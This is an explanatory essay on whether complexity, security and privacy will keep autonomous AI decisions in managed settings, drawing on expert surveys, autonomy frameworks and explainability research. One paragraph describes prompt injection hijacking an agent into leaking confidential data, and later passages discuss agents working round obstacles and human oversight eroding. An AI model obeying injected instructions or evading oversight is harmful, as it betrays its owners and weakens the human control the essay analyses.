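# Will complexity, security and privacy keep autonomous AI decisions confined to managed settings?

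## What the forecast says and how to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people normally do by thinking, such as recognising a face, drafting a letter or choosing a route. Some AI systems only give advice for a person to act on. Others act on their own output. They steer cars, block bank transactions and, when developers connect a language model to other software, send messages, edit records and make payments. Forecasters disagree about how much people will let these systems do alone when a mistake could hurt someone.

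Mike Liebhold, a retired fellow of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California, predicted in 2022 that by 2035 AI would have successful full autonomy over important decisions "only in secure and well-managed and controlled applications", with highly skilled staff in charge. He expected AI to assist human decisions far more widely than it replaced them, and gave complexity, security and privacy as his reasons. The prediction appears in *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Anderson and Rainie's collection of expert opinion.

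Complexity makes AI decisions hard to understand. A modern AI system's behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from those numbers. Liebhold wrote that computers already offer more capabilities than people can understand and use effectively, and that designers have many years of work ahead before machines can reliably summarise and explain what they do. Explainability is the degree to which people can learn the true reasons for a system's decision. When it is low, a bank manager cannot tell a sound loan refusal from a faulty one, and so has reason to use the system only for cases that can be checked another way.

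Security problems come from hostile people, who can design inputs to make an AI system fail or misbehave. These are called adversarial attacks. The form most relevant to systems with access to email and the web is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the system will read. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe how an outsider could hijack a system, have it send out confidential information, and then use that information to harm the owner's reputation or finances and to pick further targets. A system that waits for approval before acting gives its owner a chance to catch such an attack.

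Privacy could also confine autonomous decisions to managed settings. To decide well for a particular person, a system needs to know that person's income, health, habits or correspondence, and people want to keep much of that to themselves. Liebhold called this a continuing tension between personalisation and surveillance. Engineers have partial remedies, such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a system's output. If these remedies fall short, operators may have to confine a system to places where they can control who sees the data, or do without the data and accept worse decisions.

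### Basic terms

An autonomous decision is one that an AI system makes and carries out without a person approving it first. Prior approval means that a person reviews each action before it takes effect, while monitoring means that a person watches the system act and can interrupt it. A monitored system therefore still makes autonomous decisions, though some definitions are stricter. Under the United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Autonomy also doesn't imply that a system has a will of its own; *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, uses the word only to mean automation without a human in the loop.

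An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that people apply the word both to a system that merely calls a tool and to one that pursues a goal through many steps.

A decision is consequential if it can seriously affect someone's health, safety, money, rights or opportunities. An insurer's refusal of a claim is consequential even when it is correct, because a wrong refusal could seriously harm the claimant. Choosing which song to play next does not meet this definition.

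A managed setting is a deployment in which an operator controls where the system works, what it may do, who watches it, or how people can stop and undo its actions. An operator can tighten one of these controls while loosening another.

### Four kinds of limit

A system's operating domain, which engineers call its "operational design domain", is the stated set of conditions in which it may act, such as place, weather, task or type of case. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sorts driving automation into levels, gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A driverless taxi that serves only certain districts of a city also has an operating domain, as does an office system that handles only invoices from existing suppliers.

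Permitted actions are what the system may do once it is inside that domain. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rank them in five steps, from lowest to highest: working on supplied text, using safe local tools, reading outside sources, making changes that are easy to reverse, and making commitments that are hard to undo, such as payments. Developers can build a limit on actions into the tool itself, so that a payment function rejects any sum above a cap whatever the model sends it. The limit then holds even if an attacker has taken over the model's instructions.

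Human supervision ranges from prior approval to monitoring. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, where work always stops at a fixed step, from escalations, where the agent stops when its confidence is low. Escalation takes less of people's time, but it works only if the agent's confidence is low in the cases it is likely to get wrong.

Being able to stop an agent or undo its actions is different from supervising it, because a manager's signature does not make a payment easier to recover. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done, so an off-switch only prevents further payments. How much an operator can undo depends heavily on the work. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework by engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil, contrasts a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can roll back, with an agent that sends control commands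 to a chemical process. Where the underlying system allows it, developers can have the agent write a draft first and make the final commitment a separate step.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It sorts agents into levels, each named after the user's role. The table applies these levels to an agent that pays a company's invoices, with an accounts clerk as the user.

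| Level | Clerk's role | What the agent does | What the clerk controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Reads an invoice and fills in the payment form when the clerk asks | The plan and every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Works through routine bills while the clerk handles disputed ones | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the monthly payments, and consults the clerk on questions such as whether to pay early for a discount | Can pause the work and request changes, but may have no direct way to take over |
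| 4 | Approver | Pays on its own, and stops only at an obstacle or at a payment that needs approval, say any above £5,000 | Sets the conditions for approval, and approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Pays everything and finds its own way round obstacles | Can read the log and switch the agent off |

The same model, with the same access to the same bank account, could fill every row. Feng and colleagues' main point is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. Zheng and colleagues compare this to employment, where a person may be fully able to do a job alone and still need permission. They expect most applications in practice to stay at the lowest three of their own five levels of permission, where agents either do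 not act on their own or act under supervision.

Safin and Balta argue that an agent that gets less human correction needs a narrower range of actions to stay reliable, and that a stronger model makes more freedom workable. Capability therefore affects how much freedom a sensible operator would allow, but it does not determine how much any operator does allow. This makes a model's rising test scores weak evidence against the forecast, and what operators let the model do is better evidence.

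The levels also need care because they describe only supervision. A level 5 invoice agent is still tightly managed if it can pay only twenty known suppliers, no more than £200 each, through a bank that holds every payment for a day. One deployment can also mix different kinds of decision. The level 4 agent in the table makes autonomous decisions about small bills but not large ones, so whether it bears on the forecast depends on which payments could seriously hurt someone. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may fail to recognise a consequential action, and they worry that a disengaged user will approve whatever appears on the screen. A clerk with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, may turn level 4 into something close to level 5 while still officially being the approver.

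### Three readings of the forecast

Liebhold's wording supports more than one prediction. Liebhold writes that full autonomy "will only gradually be successfully applied", which suggests that the limits will loosen over time, but also expects the same weaknesses to "still" constrain it in 2035. It helps to separate three readings, because the same observation can support one and weaken another.

The permanent reading of the forecast is that AI autonomy will always be confined to managed settings. Evidence would support this reading if the limits stayed in place even after a system had spent years making fewer serious errors than people in the same job. A lasting deployment in which AI makes consequential decisions without special limits would be evidence against it. Limits that kept widening with no sign of stopping would be weaker evidence against it. Evidence up to 2035 could show at most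 that the limits had remained in place so far, because no finite record can confirm a claim about all time.

On the provisional reading, autonomy stays confined until operators have shown that it is reliable, and then the limits widen. The computer scientist Raymond Perrault took roughly this view in Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, doubting that self-driving cars would operate at scale "except in controlled conditions" before highly reliable AI was available. Limits that widen after a good safety record and tighten after a bad one would support this reading. It would fail if operators kept the limits despite a good record, or dropped them without one because a competitor had done so.

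Safin and Balta describe a small case of the provisional pattern. A public body used agents to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department, and the designers considered having an expert approve each dispatch. As the classifier's accuracy improved, they left that checkpoint out of the working system and sent only low-confidence items to a person. This is modest evidence, because a misdirected email does little harm and its recipient will probably notice the mistake. Testing this reading where more is at stake would need a measure of reliability that does not depend on the operator's decision to relax oversight. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent alone, then adding human help a little at a time and recording the least help with which it passes a set standard. If that amount fell sharply but operators still approved every action, something other than reliability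 would be keeping the limits in place.

The causal reading says that the limits exist because of complexity, security and privacy, and it is compatible with either of the other readings. The best evidence for it would be a change in one of these three followed by a change in the limits. For example, companies might start letting agents read outside email unattended after a new defence against prompt injection appears. It would count against this reading if the limits stayed the same after such a fix, or if they changed with insurance prices, running costs or customer preferences. SAE International mentions in a footnote that an operating domain may reflect revenue potential and risk management strategy rather than a technological limitation. Zheng and colleagues tie the permitted level to the accountability an organisation is willing to assume, which is also not one of Liebhold's three reasons.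 An operator's stated reason is useful but not conclusive evidence, since it is easier to tell customers that a limit is for security than that it is there to avoid lawsuits.

### Where management begins

Every system in use has some limit. Even the level 5 agent of Feng and colleagues has an off-switch, and ordinary office software requires a password and is subject to the law. If all of this counts as management, no deployment could refute the forecast. Liebhold's word "successful" also makes the forecast harder to refute, because a defender can dismiss any unmanaged deployment that goes wrong as unsuccessful.

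A more useful yardstick is the limits placed on people. SAE International defines its highest level of driving automation in a similar way. A Level 5 vehicle has to manage the roads and conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage, so it need not get through a flood or a white-out snowstorm. A Level 4 vehicle also drives without supervision, but only inside a stated domain. By analogy, for testing the forecast, an AI system is in a managed setting when its operator holds it to at least one limit clearly tighter than those on a qualified person doing the same work. Limits of all four kinds can qualify. An off-switch, an activity log and a yearly audit do not, because employers can also suspend staff, keep records of their work and audit them. Supervision qualifies when someone approves actions beforehand or watches in order to intervene, and employees in that job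 would not normally be supervised in this way.

Suppose an accounts clerk can pay bills of up to £10,000 without a second signature. An AI agent with the same authority and audits is not in a managed setting, even if it has a very good off-switch, but an agent capped at £500 is.

The forecast fails in a field if AI systems there routinely make consequential autonomous decisions outside managed settings, and go on doing so. A deployment that continues despite its errors refutes the forecast even if nobody would call it successful, but a trial that the operator abandons after an accident does not. The test applies to each deployment rather than to the product, much as the Automated Vehicles Act lets one vehicle pass the self-driving test in some locations and fail it in others. It works least well where no person could do the job at all, as in trading at speeds beyond human reaction. The nearest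 human job then has to serve as the comparison, so the answer will be rough.

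## What surveys of experts predict

Liebhold's forecast is one of hundreds of answers that Anderson and Rainie collected for Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina. They invited more than 10,000 people by email, and 540 answered between 29 June and 8 August 2022. The main question was whether AI systems in 2035 would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. 56% said no and 44% said yes.

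That split concerns control by users, so it bears only indirectly on managed settings. Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide on small loans by itself while staff watch it and can halt it. The applicants control nothing, which is a reason to answer no, but the bank is also a managed setting of the kind Liebhold expected. An expert might instead answer yes because people will be able to buy an AI assistant that invests their savings as they instruct, with as much freedom as a human investment manager. Liebhold's forecast would be wrong about that assistant, even though its owners are easily in control. The 56% could therefore include people who agree with Liebhold and people who expect the reverse.

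Respondents also read the question in different ways. Stephen Downes, who works on digital technology at the National Research Council of Canada, told Anderson and Rainie that it could mean that controllable technology is possible, that some will exist, or that most technology will be controllable. He was sure such technology would exist but unsure whether people would use it. Steven Miller, a former professor at Singapore Management University, rejected the choice between yes and no and expected both kinds of design on a large scale. Anderson and Rainie describe the 44% in one place as people who agreed with the statement and in another as people who "hope or expect" it to come true, so the figure may include people who hoped for that outcome without predicting it.

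The respondents were volunteers who could pass the invitation on to others, so the percentages describe only the people who answered. Of the 342 who named their main area of interest, 37% were professors or teachers, 15% were futurists or consultants, 7% were technology developers or administrators, and 5% were entrepreneurs or business leaders. Few of them, then, were likely to decide whether a hospital or a bank lets a system act alone. The written answers are more useful than the totals because they include reasons, which readers can check against events.

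### Respondents who expected limits

Liebhold joined complexity, security and privacy in one answer, but more loosely than the published version suggests. Anderson and Rainie put the answer under a heading that names all three as constraints on the success of AI systems. Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023) prints the longer original answer without the heading. There Liebhold names security and privacy as the constraints on full autonomy and discusses complexity in a separate last paragraph, as a design problem. Of the three reasons, complexity has the weakest link to confinement in Liebhold's own text.

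Raymond Perrault doubted self-driving cars outside controlled conditions for a different reason, their reliability. In an essay published by Pew Research Center, Perrault argued that AI trained on large amounts of data still handled symbolic information, such as explicit facts and rules, badly, and that this had to improve before the cars were robust and verifiable enough to run at scale. Perrault expected researchers to solve the problem eventually but didn't know when. Readers can check this forecast against the record of driverless taxis.

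Perrault was firmer on medicine and could not see life-and-death health decisions "ever being completely automated", but thought people might delegate many simple investment decisions. The rule behind these judgments is that humans need more control as the risk of an error rises and as its consequences get worse. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the limits on cars should be temporary and those on medicine permanent, since car crashes and wrong treatments can both kill. Something else must separate the two cases, perhaps a view about what patients will accept.

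Neil McLachlan, a consultant, came closest to Liebhold's view of where autonomy would be allowed. McLachlan told Anderson and Rainie that people would keep most life-and-death decisions, and that full automation might suit minor matters such as when to service a car. But McLachlan thought greater automation might be possible in "highly controlled but technology-rich environments", such as rail traffic management under the European Train Control System, which supervises the speed and movement of trains. A mistake there could kill many people, so the stakes alone don't determine how much autonomy a system gets. Trains run on fixed track, and the railway controls what else may use it, which removes most of the surprises a car meets on a public street.

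A senior research scientist at Google, who stayed anonymous, also thought full autonomy unworkable but expected people to try it anyway. The scientist argued that no system without common-sense knowledge should have full autonomy, and that common sense was at least ten years away. The scientist predicted that people would release autonomous systems too early, that there would be "a few disasters", and that bans would follow. Unlike Liebhold, the scientist expected operators not to confine their systems until governments stepped in. The prediction leaves open whether governments would ban a system everywhere or only outside approved sites, and only the second kind of ban would confine autonomous systems to managed settings.

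Other respondents expected limits for social reasons. Jenny Davis, a sociologist at the Australian National University, predicted nearly full automation in consumer markets, the sorting of job applications and the operation of driverless vehicles. In medicine and criminal sentencing, Davis expected human control to survive because the public and the high-status professionals who now make the decisions would resist losing it. Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, thought that people would never hand over difficult, one-off decisions when they disagree about the goal, because doing so would make the decisions harder to justify and put those responsible in jeopardy. An internet pioneer at a large software company pointed to uninsurable legal liability.

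If Davis is right, even a perfect defence against hackers would not persuade surgeons to let AI take over. That would count against the forecast if it is read as saying that complexity, security and privacy cause the limits. The canvassing didn't ask respondents to rank the reasons, so it can't establish how common each one is. But it shows that people can expect the same limits as Liebhold for different reasons.

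### Opaque systems that people use anyway

Many respondents complained that AI is hard to understand. A computer science professor at an Ivy League university told Anderson and Rainie that even engineers struggled to understand models like GPT-3, a language model of the time. A designer of cybersecurity software described analysis so complex that the program could not explain its reasoning and people could not coach it towards better decisions. Both respondents were explaining why people would lose control of AI systems in use. Although their points sound like arguments for Liebhold's view, neither predicted that operators would keep such systems out of use or confine them to managed settings.

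Micah Altman, a social and information scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagreed with Liebhold. He expected automated processes to make most of companies' and governments' important decisions about people. He thought methods for explaining those decisions were improving too slowly to catch up with adoption over the next 15 years. In the most visible cases, a person might keep the final say but would see mainly automated summaries and scores, and could do little more than catch obvious anomalies. At a bank that worked this way, loan officers would formally supervise decisions but rarely change them.

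Altman also gave a reason why operators might accept an opaque system. In principle, people can rerun, trace and audit automated decisions far more often than those made by a human bureaucracy. A bank that can't explain one refusal could still test the system on thousands of past applications and see how often it went wrong. If that is enough for the bank and its regulator, poor explainability need not confine the system to managed settings. Altman thought auditing also needed substantial improvement, so in 2022 this was still only a possible future workaround.

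Jim Fenton, a network privacy and security consultant, thought opacity could lead to limits on AI. Companies were using AI to block people from doing things that looked fraudulent, and those people had little chance of appeal because the software gave no basis for its decisions. Fenton expected lawsuits to have separated appropriate uses from inappropriate ones by 2035. On this view, opacity confines AI only where people can sue over its decisions, so its effect is hard to separate from that of liability.

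On privacy, Ayden Férdeline, a technologist in Berlin, observed that people tell pollsters their privacy is compromised, yet billions of them use Facebook and Google and hardly anyone installs an ad blocker. If people treat AI the same way, the tension between personalisation and privacy will persist, as Liebhold said, but it won't keep many systems confined. On security, Jaak Tepandi, a professor emeritus at Tallinn University of Technology, warned of attacks by states and individuals and said it was essential to manage AI decisions in critical infrastructure. This is close to Liebhold's view, but Tepandi was saying what people ought to do, which is weak evidence that they will do it.

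### Convenience, cost and speed

The respondents who expected autonomy to spread mostly cited ordinary motives. Alan Inouye of the American Library Association told Anderson and Rainie that many or most users don't want control as long as the system's choices are roughly right. Bryan Alexander, a futurist, added that some people would rather deal with software than with other people, and that almost nobody enjoys bureaucracy. Much of the evidence for this comes from low-stakes decisions, such as Inouye's examples of Google's search results and Amazon's recommendations. People who accept a book recommendation without thinking may still want a doctor to choose their operation.

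Cost is a reason to automate in more settings, because the organisation that saves the money is often not the one that suffers from a mistake. Sean Mead, a strategy consultant, predicted that by 2035 cost control, speed and the wish for less ambiguity would cut people out of most decisions. Andre Popov, an engineer at Microsoft, said this was already happening wherever possible, and named stock trading and the operation of vehicles. Tom Wolzein, a media executive, thought that without enforced legislation, organisations would eventually save money by removing the human even from systems built with a button for human intervention. Henning Schulzrinne, an internet engineer, expected high-volume decisions on jobs, credit and rented flats to be automatic, while people with high incomes would still get individual treatment.

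If price decides how closely AI systems are supervised, as Schulzrinne predicts, the people who would be hurt most by a wrong refusal of credit will more often face a system that no one is watching closely. One might expect the opposite, with the most careful supervision where a mistake would hurt most.

In the essay published by Pew Research Center, Jamais Cascio, a fellow of the Institute for the Future (also Liebhold's organisation), argued that machines can usually act far faster than people. Where the first to act gains an overwhelming advantage, a competitor who waits for human approval will lose to one who doesn't. Each competitor therefore has a reason to drop the approval, even if all of them would be safer keeping it. Cascio expected human guidance in these contests to shrink over time. A system that did well in one place could also be copied to every other device at once, so success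 would spread faster than it does among people.

This is the best argument in the canvassing against lasting confinement, but it applies to only some decisions. Cascio mainly had military operations in mind and mentioned algorithmic trading as an example. A hospital gains little by choosing a treatment a second before another hospital does. Even where speed is decisive, it mainly rules out prior approval. A stock exchange can still cap the size of an automated order, and an army can still restrict a weapon to a stated area. So competition over speed could remove prior approval and still leave the system in a managed setting. It would prove the forecast wrong only if competitors also found the caps and boundaries too burdensome and nobody could force them to comply.

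### Expert opinion after ChatGPT

All of these answers predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, nearly four months after the canvassing closed. Some now look less convincing. The Google scientist's argument assumed that common sense would remain out of AI's reach for ten years, but language models have since become much better at everyday reasoning. Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, ruled out the arrival by 2035 of AI assistants that would make new technology easy for everyone to use, because he thought the field was preoccupied with mimicry based on vast amounts of data. The arguments about cost, liability and professional resistance depend much less on what AI could do in 2022, so they have held up better.

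Elon University has since run a new canvassing without Pew. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports answers from 386 experts, given between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026. This sample was not random either. Of the experts, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and in society's main systems within ten years, and another 13% expected this in 20 to 30 years. When asked about that more advanced stage, 56% said AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions.

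The wording behind the last figure is too broad for it to be strong evidence against confinement. It covers both influencing a decision, as a route suggestion does, and controlling one, as a system that cancels someone's insurance does. An expert who expected many suggestions but no autonomous cancellations could truthfully have been among the 56%. The figure matches the 56% from 2022 by coincidence, since the two groups answered different questions.

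The experts urged governments to set enforceable legal boundaries for AI and to require independent safety audits before release. They wanted developers to build in stopping points where human overseers would reflect on a choice, and businesses to prohibit AI in some areas of work. Several of these limits are typical of managed settings. In 2022 Liebhold had predicted that success would require such limits, whereas these experts were calling for them, presumably because they did not trust operators to adopt them unprompted. Roger Spitz, one of the respondents, shared Liebhold's premise about complexity but feared the opposite outcome, that people would become dangerously reliant on systems they do not understand.

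### What AI researchers expect of explanations

A survey of people who publish AI research gives a more precise answer on one of Liebhold's three reasons. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. To meet the question's definition, the AI must correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand, whether or not the decision is right. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that only 20% of the 912 researchers who answered put the chance above even. The median answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability of 10% to 40%.

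The same survey also asked about 2043, and the median answer was an even chance, or 40% to 60%. Some of the rise in optimism between the 2028 and 2043 answers may reflect an easier question rather than expected progress. The 2028 question asked whether typical systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, while the 2043 question asked whether at least some leading systems could, so one unusually transparent model would be enough for a yes.

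These answers, from people who know the technology well, support Liebhold's premise that AI will remain hard to explain. They don't show whether poor explanations will keep AI confined. Altman, for example, expected both poor explanations and rapid adoption. The question was also about users, but the person who decides how much freedom a system gets is usually an operator, who may have test results and records that users don't see.

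### Forecasts that can be scored

Liebhold, Perrault, McLachlan and the Google scientist gave no probabilities, so no one can say later how good their forecasts were. A forecast can be scored if it gives a probability for a clearly defined event. One common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16.

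The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, runs an expert panel on AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics. The median doesn't show how widely the experts disagreed or how uncertain each one was. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

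Because the panel questions the same people repeatedly, it can also show whether they change their minds. A comparison of the 2022 and 2026 canvassings can't, since both the wording and the respondents changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example of how hard it is to interpret differences between surveys. The median date that researchers gave for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in Grace and colleagues' survey of 2023. Researchers may have learned from the progress in between, or they may have kept to an old habit of placing it 15 to 25 years away. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the panel's members expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than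 they had nine months earlier. That impact could come from either confined or unconfined systems.

Two of the panel's questions are closer to Liebhold's forecast. One of them, asked in May and June 2026 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was how likely a major government was to restrict the release of an AI model. This is similar to the Google scientist's prediction of disasters and bans, but easier to test. However, a restriction on release determines who can obtain a model, while Liebhold's forecast is about what operators let it do once they have it.

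The other question, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, is when self-driving cars will account for 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. It has a clear measure and concerns decisions that can kill. But companies could reach 20% with cars that never leave approved districts of the largest cities, and Liebhold would still be right. To test Liebhold's forecast, the organisers would have to ask when a driverless taxi will accept any trip that a human driver in the same city would accept, at any hour and in the same weather, without a human monitor ready to intervene.

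## Theory: opaque decisions and the cost of checking them

Liebhold named complexity as a problem without setting out how it would confine AI. A fuller version of the argument has four steps:

1. Modern AI systems are too complex for anyone to learn the true reasons for their decisions.
2. If nobody can learn the reasons, nobody can verify that the decisions are sound.
3. Nobody should trust a system with serious decisions that nobody can verify.
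4. Institutions will therefore keep such systems under supervision.

Mathematicians and engineers can test the claims about reasons and verification. The claim about trust is a moral one, and the claim about institutions is a prediction. The prediction doesn't follow from the moral claim, because a bank can do what it shouldn't. The prediction also depends on the assumption that supervision would help, but a supervisor who can't learn the system's reasons may have little basis for judging its decisions.

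### Why simple explanations leave something out

Engineers often explain an AI system by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because a perfect imitation could replace the original. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) makes this formal by measuring a model's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes the same outputs. Any explanation shorter than that program must get some output wrong, because otherwise it would be the shortest program.

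On its own, this theorem only weakly supports the argument from complexity, because an explanation that was wrong once in a million cases would be consistent with the theorem and good enough for most purposes.

Rudin worries, more practically, that an explanation can match a system's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and that model depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS itself may not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a program that used only those two could produce the same pattern.

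### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Feature attribution is a common way to explain a single decision. Suppose a bank's model scores the average applicant 60 and one applicant 40. An attribution method divides the difference of −20 among the inputs, perhaps −25 for debts, −5 for a short time in the job and +10 for income. Two popular methods are SHAP and Integrated Gradients. SHAP averages how much each input changes the score when it is added to different sets of the other inputs. Integrated Gradients moves from a baseline case to the applicant's in small steps and adds up each input's effect along the way.

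Both methods are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the whole difference. They are also linear, so if a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on that input's effect. But an applicant usually wants to know whether a change in income or debts would change the decision, which neither property addresses.

Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. An applicant who earns £50,000 scores 50, and the baseline is someone who earns £20,000 and scores 30. Under completeness, the method must attribute +20 to income, the difference between the two scores. If scores peak at £40,000 and then fall, a pay rise would lower the applicant's score even though the attribution for income is positive.

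*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general. It considers a user who sees only the attribution and has to say whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. The user has one guaranteed success rate for models where the score would rise and another for models where it would fall. With any complete and linear method, the two guaranteed rates can't add up to more than 100%, which the user could achieve by tossing a coin (50% for each).

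The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant's case but differ far from it by just enough to produce the same attribution. It requires a baseline that includes cases some distance from the applicant's, and a type of model flexible enough to allow both behaviors, such as a neural network of reasonable size.

A guarantee across every possible model is hard to meet, and the methods might do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested them on neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods, which use only small changes around the case, sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on the images.

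There are several ways to avoid the theorem's limits. Most attribution methods work on linear models, and the simple gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, is reliable for questions about tiny changes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also gives a positive result for methods that credit groups of inputs instead of one input at a time.

Engineers can also skip the attribution and rerun the model with different inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, assuming the output never changes faster than the inputs do. For one input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting the effect after five runs, with no false alarms. For ten inputs together, a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. Because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, this method suits a loan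 model with a few inputs far better than an agent that reads a whole case file.

The ability to rerun a model weakens the claim that verifying a decision requires knowing the reasons for it. By changing the income figure and rerunning the model, a bank can establish that £5,000 more would have changed a refusal, without knowing how the model works inside. Approximate explanations may also be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that they can improve doctors' working understanding of a system and the combined accuracy of doctors and AI.

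### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes that people stop using opaque models for serious decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well. The longer form also creates more chances for error. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

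Rudin argues that with structured data, such as tables whose columns have a clear meaning, people don't have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read, though many engineers believe they do. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1%. The team gained more from reading the models and then finding and correcting faults in the data than from changing algorithms.

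If Rudin is right, complexity is an avoidable obstacle for decisions such as small loans, and a bank could let a readable model make them alone. The argument doesn't carry over well to agents. Rudin grants that deep learning brings major gains on images, where a readable model is harder to define, and nobody has found a short list of rules that lets a program process a customer's email and decide what to do about it.

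COMPAS also bears on the prediction about institutions, because courts adopted it for bail and parole even though it is opaque and a readable program could do as well. Judges still made the decisions, so this is not a case of AI autonomy. Rudin attributes the adoption partly to commercial incentives, since a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but could hardly do so for three published rules.

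### Tested reliability in place of an explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without being sure why it helps. They trust these drugs because of the results. Some philosophers think people can trust AI on the same grounds, a view known as computational reliabilism. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a process as reliable if it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use it. Reliability gives people a reason to act on the process's outputs, though new evidence can defeat that reason.

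In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) compare AI with medicine in detail. Clinical trials establish that a drug works, and at what dose, for which type of patient and under what conditions. An AI system needs similar limits on who operates it, what data it receives and what it is used for. Ratti and Zuchowski mention image classifiers that learn to rely on non-medical information encoded in the images, and a hypothetical COVID-19 classifier that gets worse as the virus mutates and the usual symptoms change.

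Reliability in tests can justify dropping prior approval, but only for cases like those tested, so a careful operator would keep the system within that operating domain. This limit fits the provisional reading of the forecast, because further tests could widen the domain. It also means that opacity could keep AI in managed settings even if everyone agreed that explanations were unnecessary.

Test results may be less informative for AI than for drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* relays the objection that a model can perform much worse even in another hospital in the same city, whereas people often expect the results of drug trials to hold elsewhere. Developers also update models that are already in use, but a manufacturer can't change a pill it has already sold. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds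 that the result of comparing a doctor with an AI system can depend on the level at which they are compared. For example, a system might outperform the average doctor but do worse than the specialist in the room.

Agents are even harder to test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. They add that testing multi-step tasks thoroughly costs too much for most organisations that deploy agents.

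### When human review pays

Operators also have to decide whether reviewing an AI system's decisions is worth the cost. Suppose the system makes an error in a share e of its decisions, and each error costs L. A reviewer catches a share c of the errors, and each review costs r. Without review, the expected loss per decision is e × L. With review, the expected cost is r plus the loss from the errors the reviewer misses, (1 − c) × e × L. Review therefore saves money when the expected loss it prevents, c × e × L, is greater than r.

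If L = $1,000, c = 0.5 and r = $2, then at an error rate of 1%, review prevents $5 of losses per decision and costs $2, so the operator keeps it. At 0.2%, it prevents only $1, and an operator who wants to save money drops it. Review breaks even at an error rate of 0.4%. On this account, operators stop supervising a system as it becomes more reliable, whether or not anyone can explain it.

The operator first has to know the error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a standard statistical rule. Dividing 3 by a given error rate yields roughly the number of consecutive error-free audited decisions needed to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. The table applies the rule to the example, leaving c and r unchanged.

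| Loss per error | Error rate below which review stops paying | Error-free audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4% | about 750 |
| $100,000 | 0.004% | about 75,000 |
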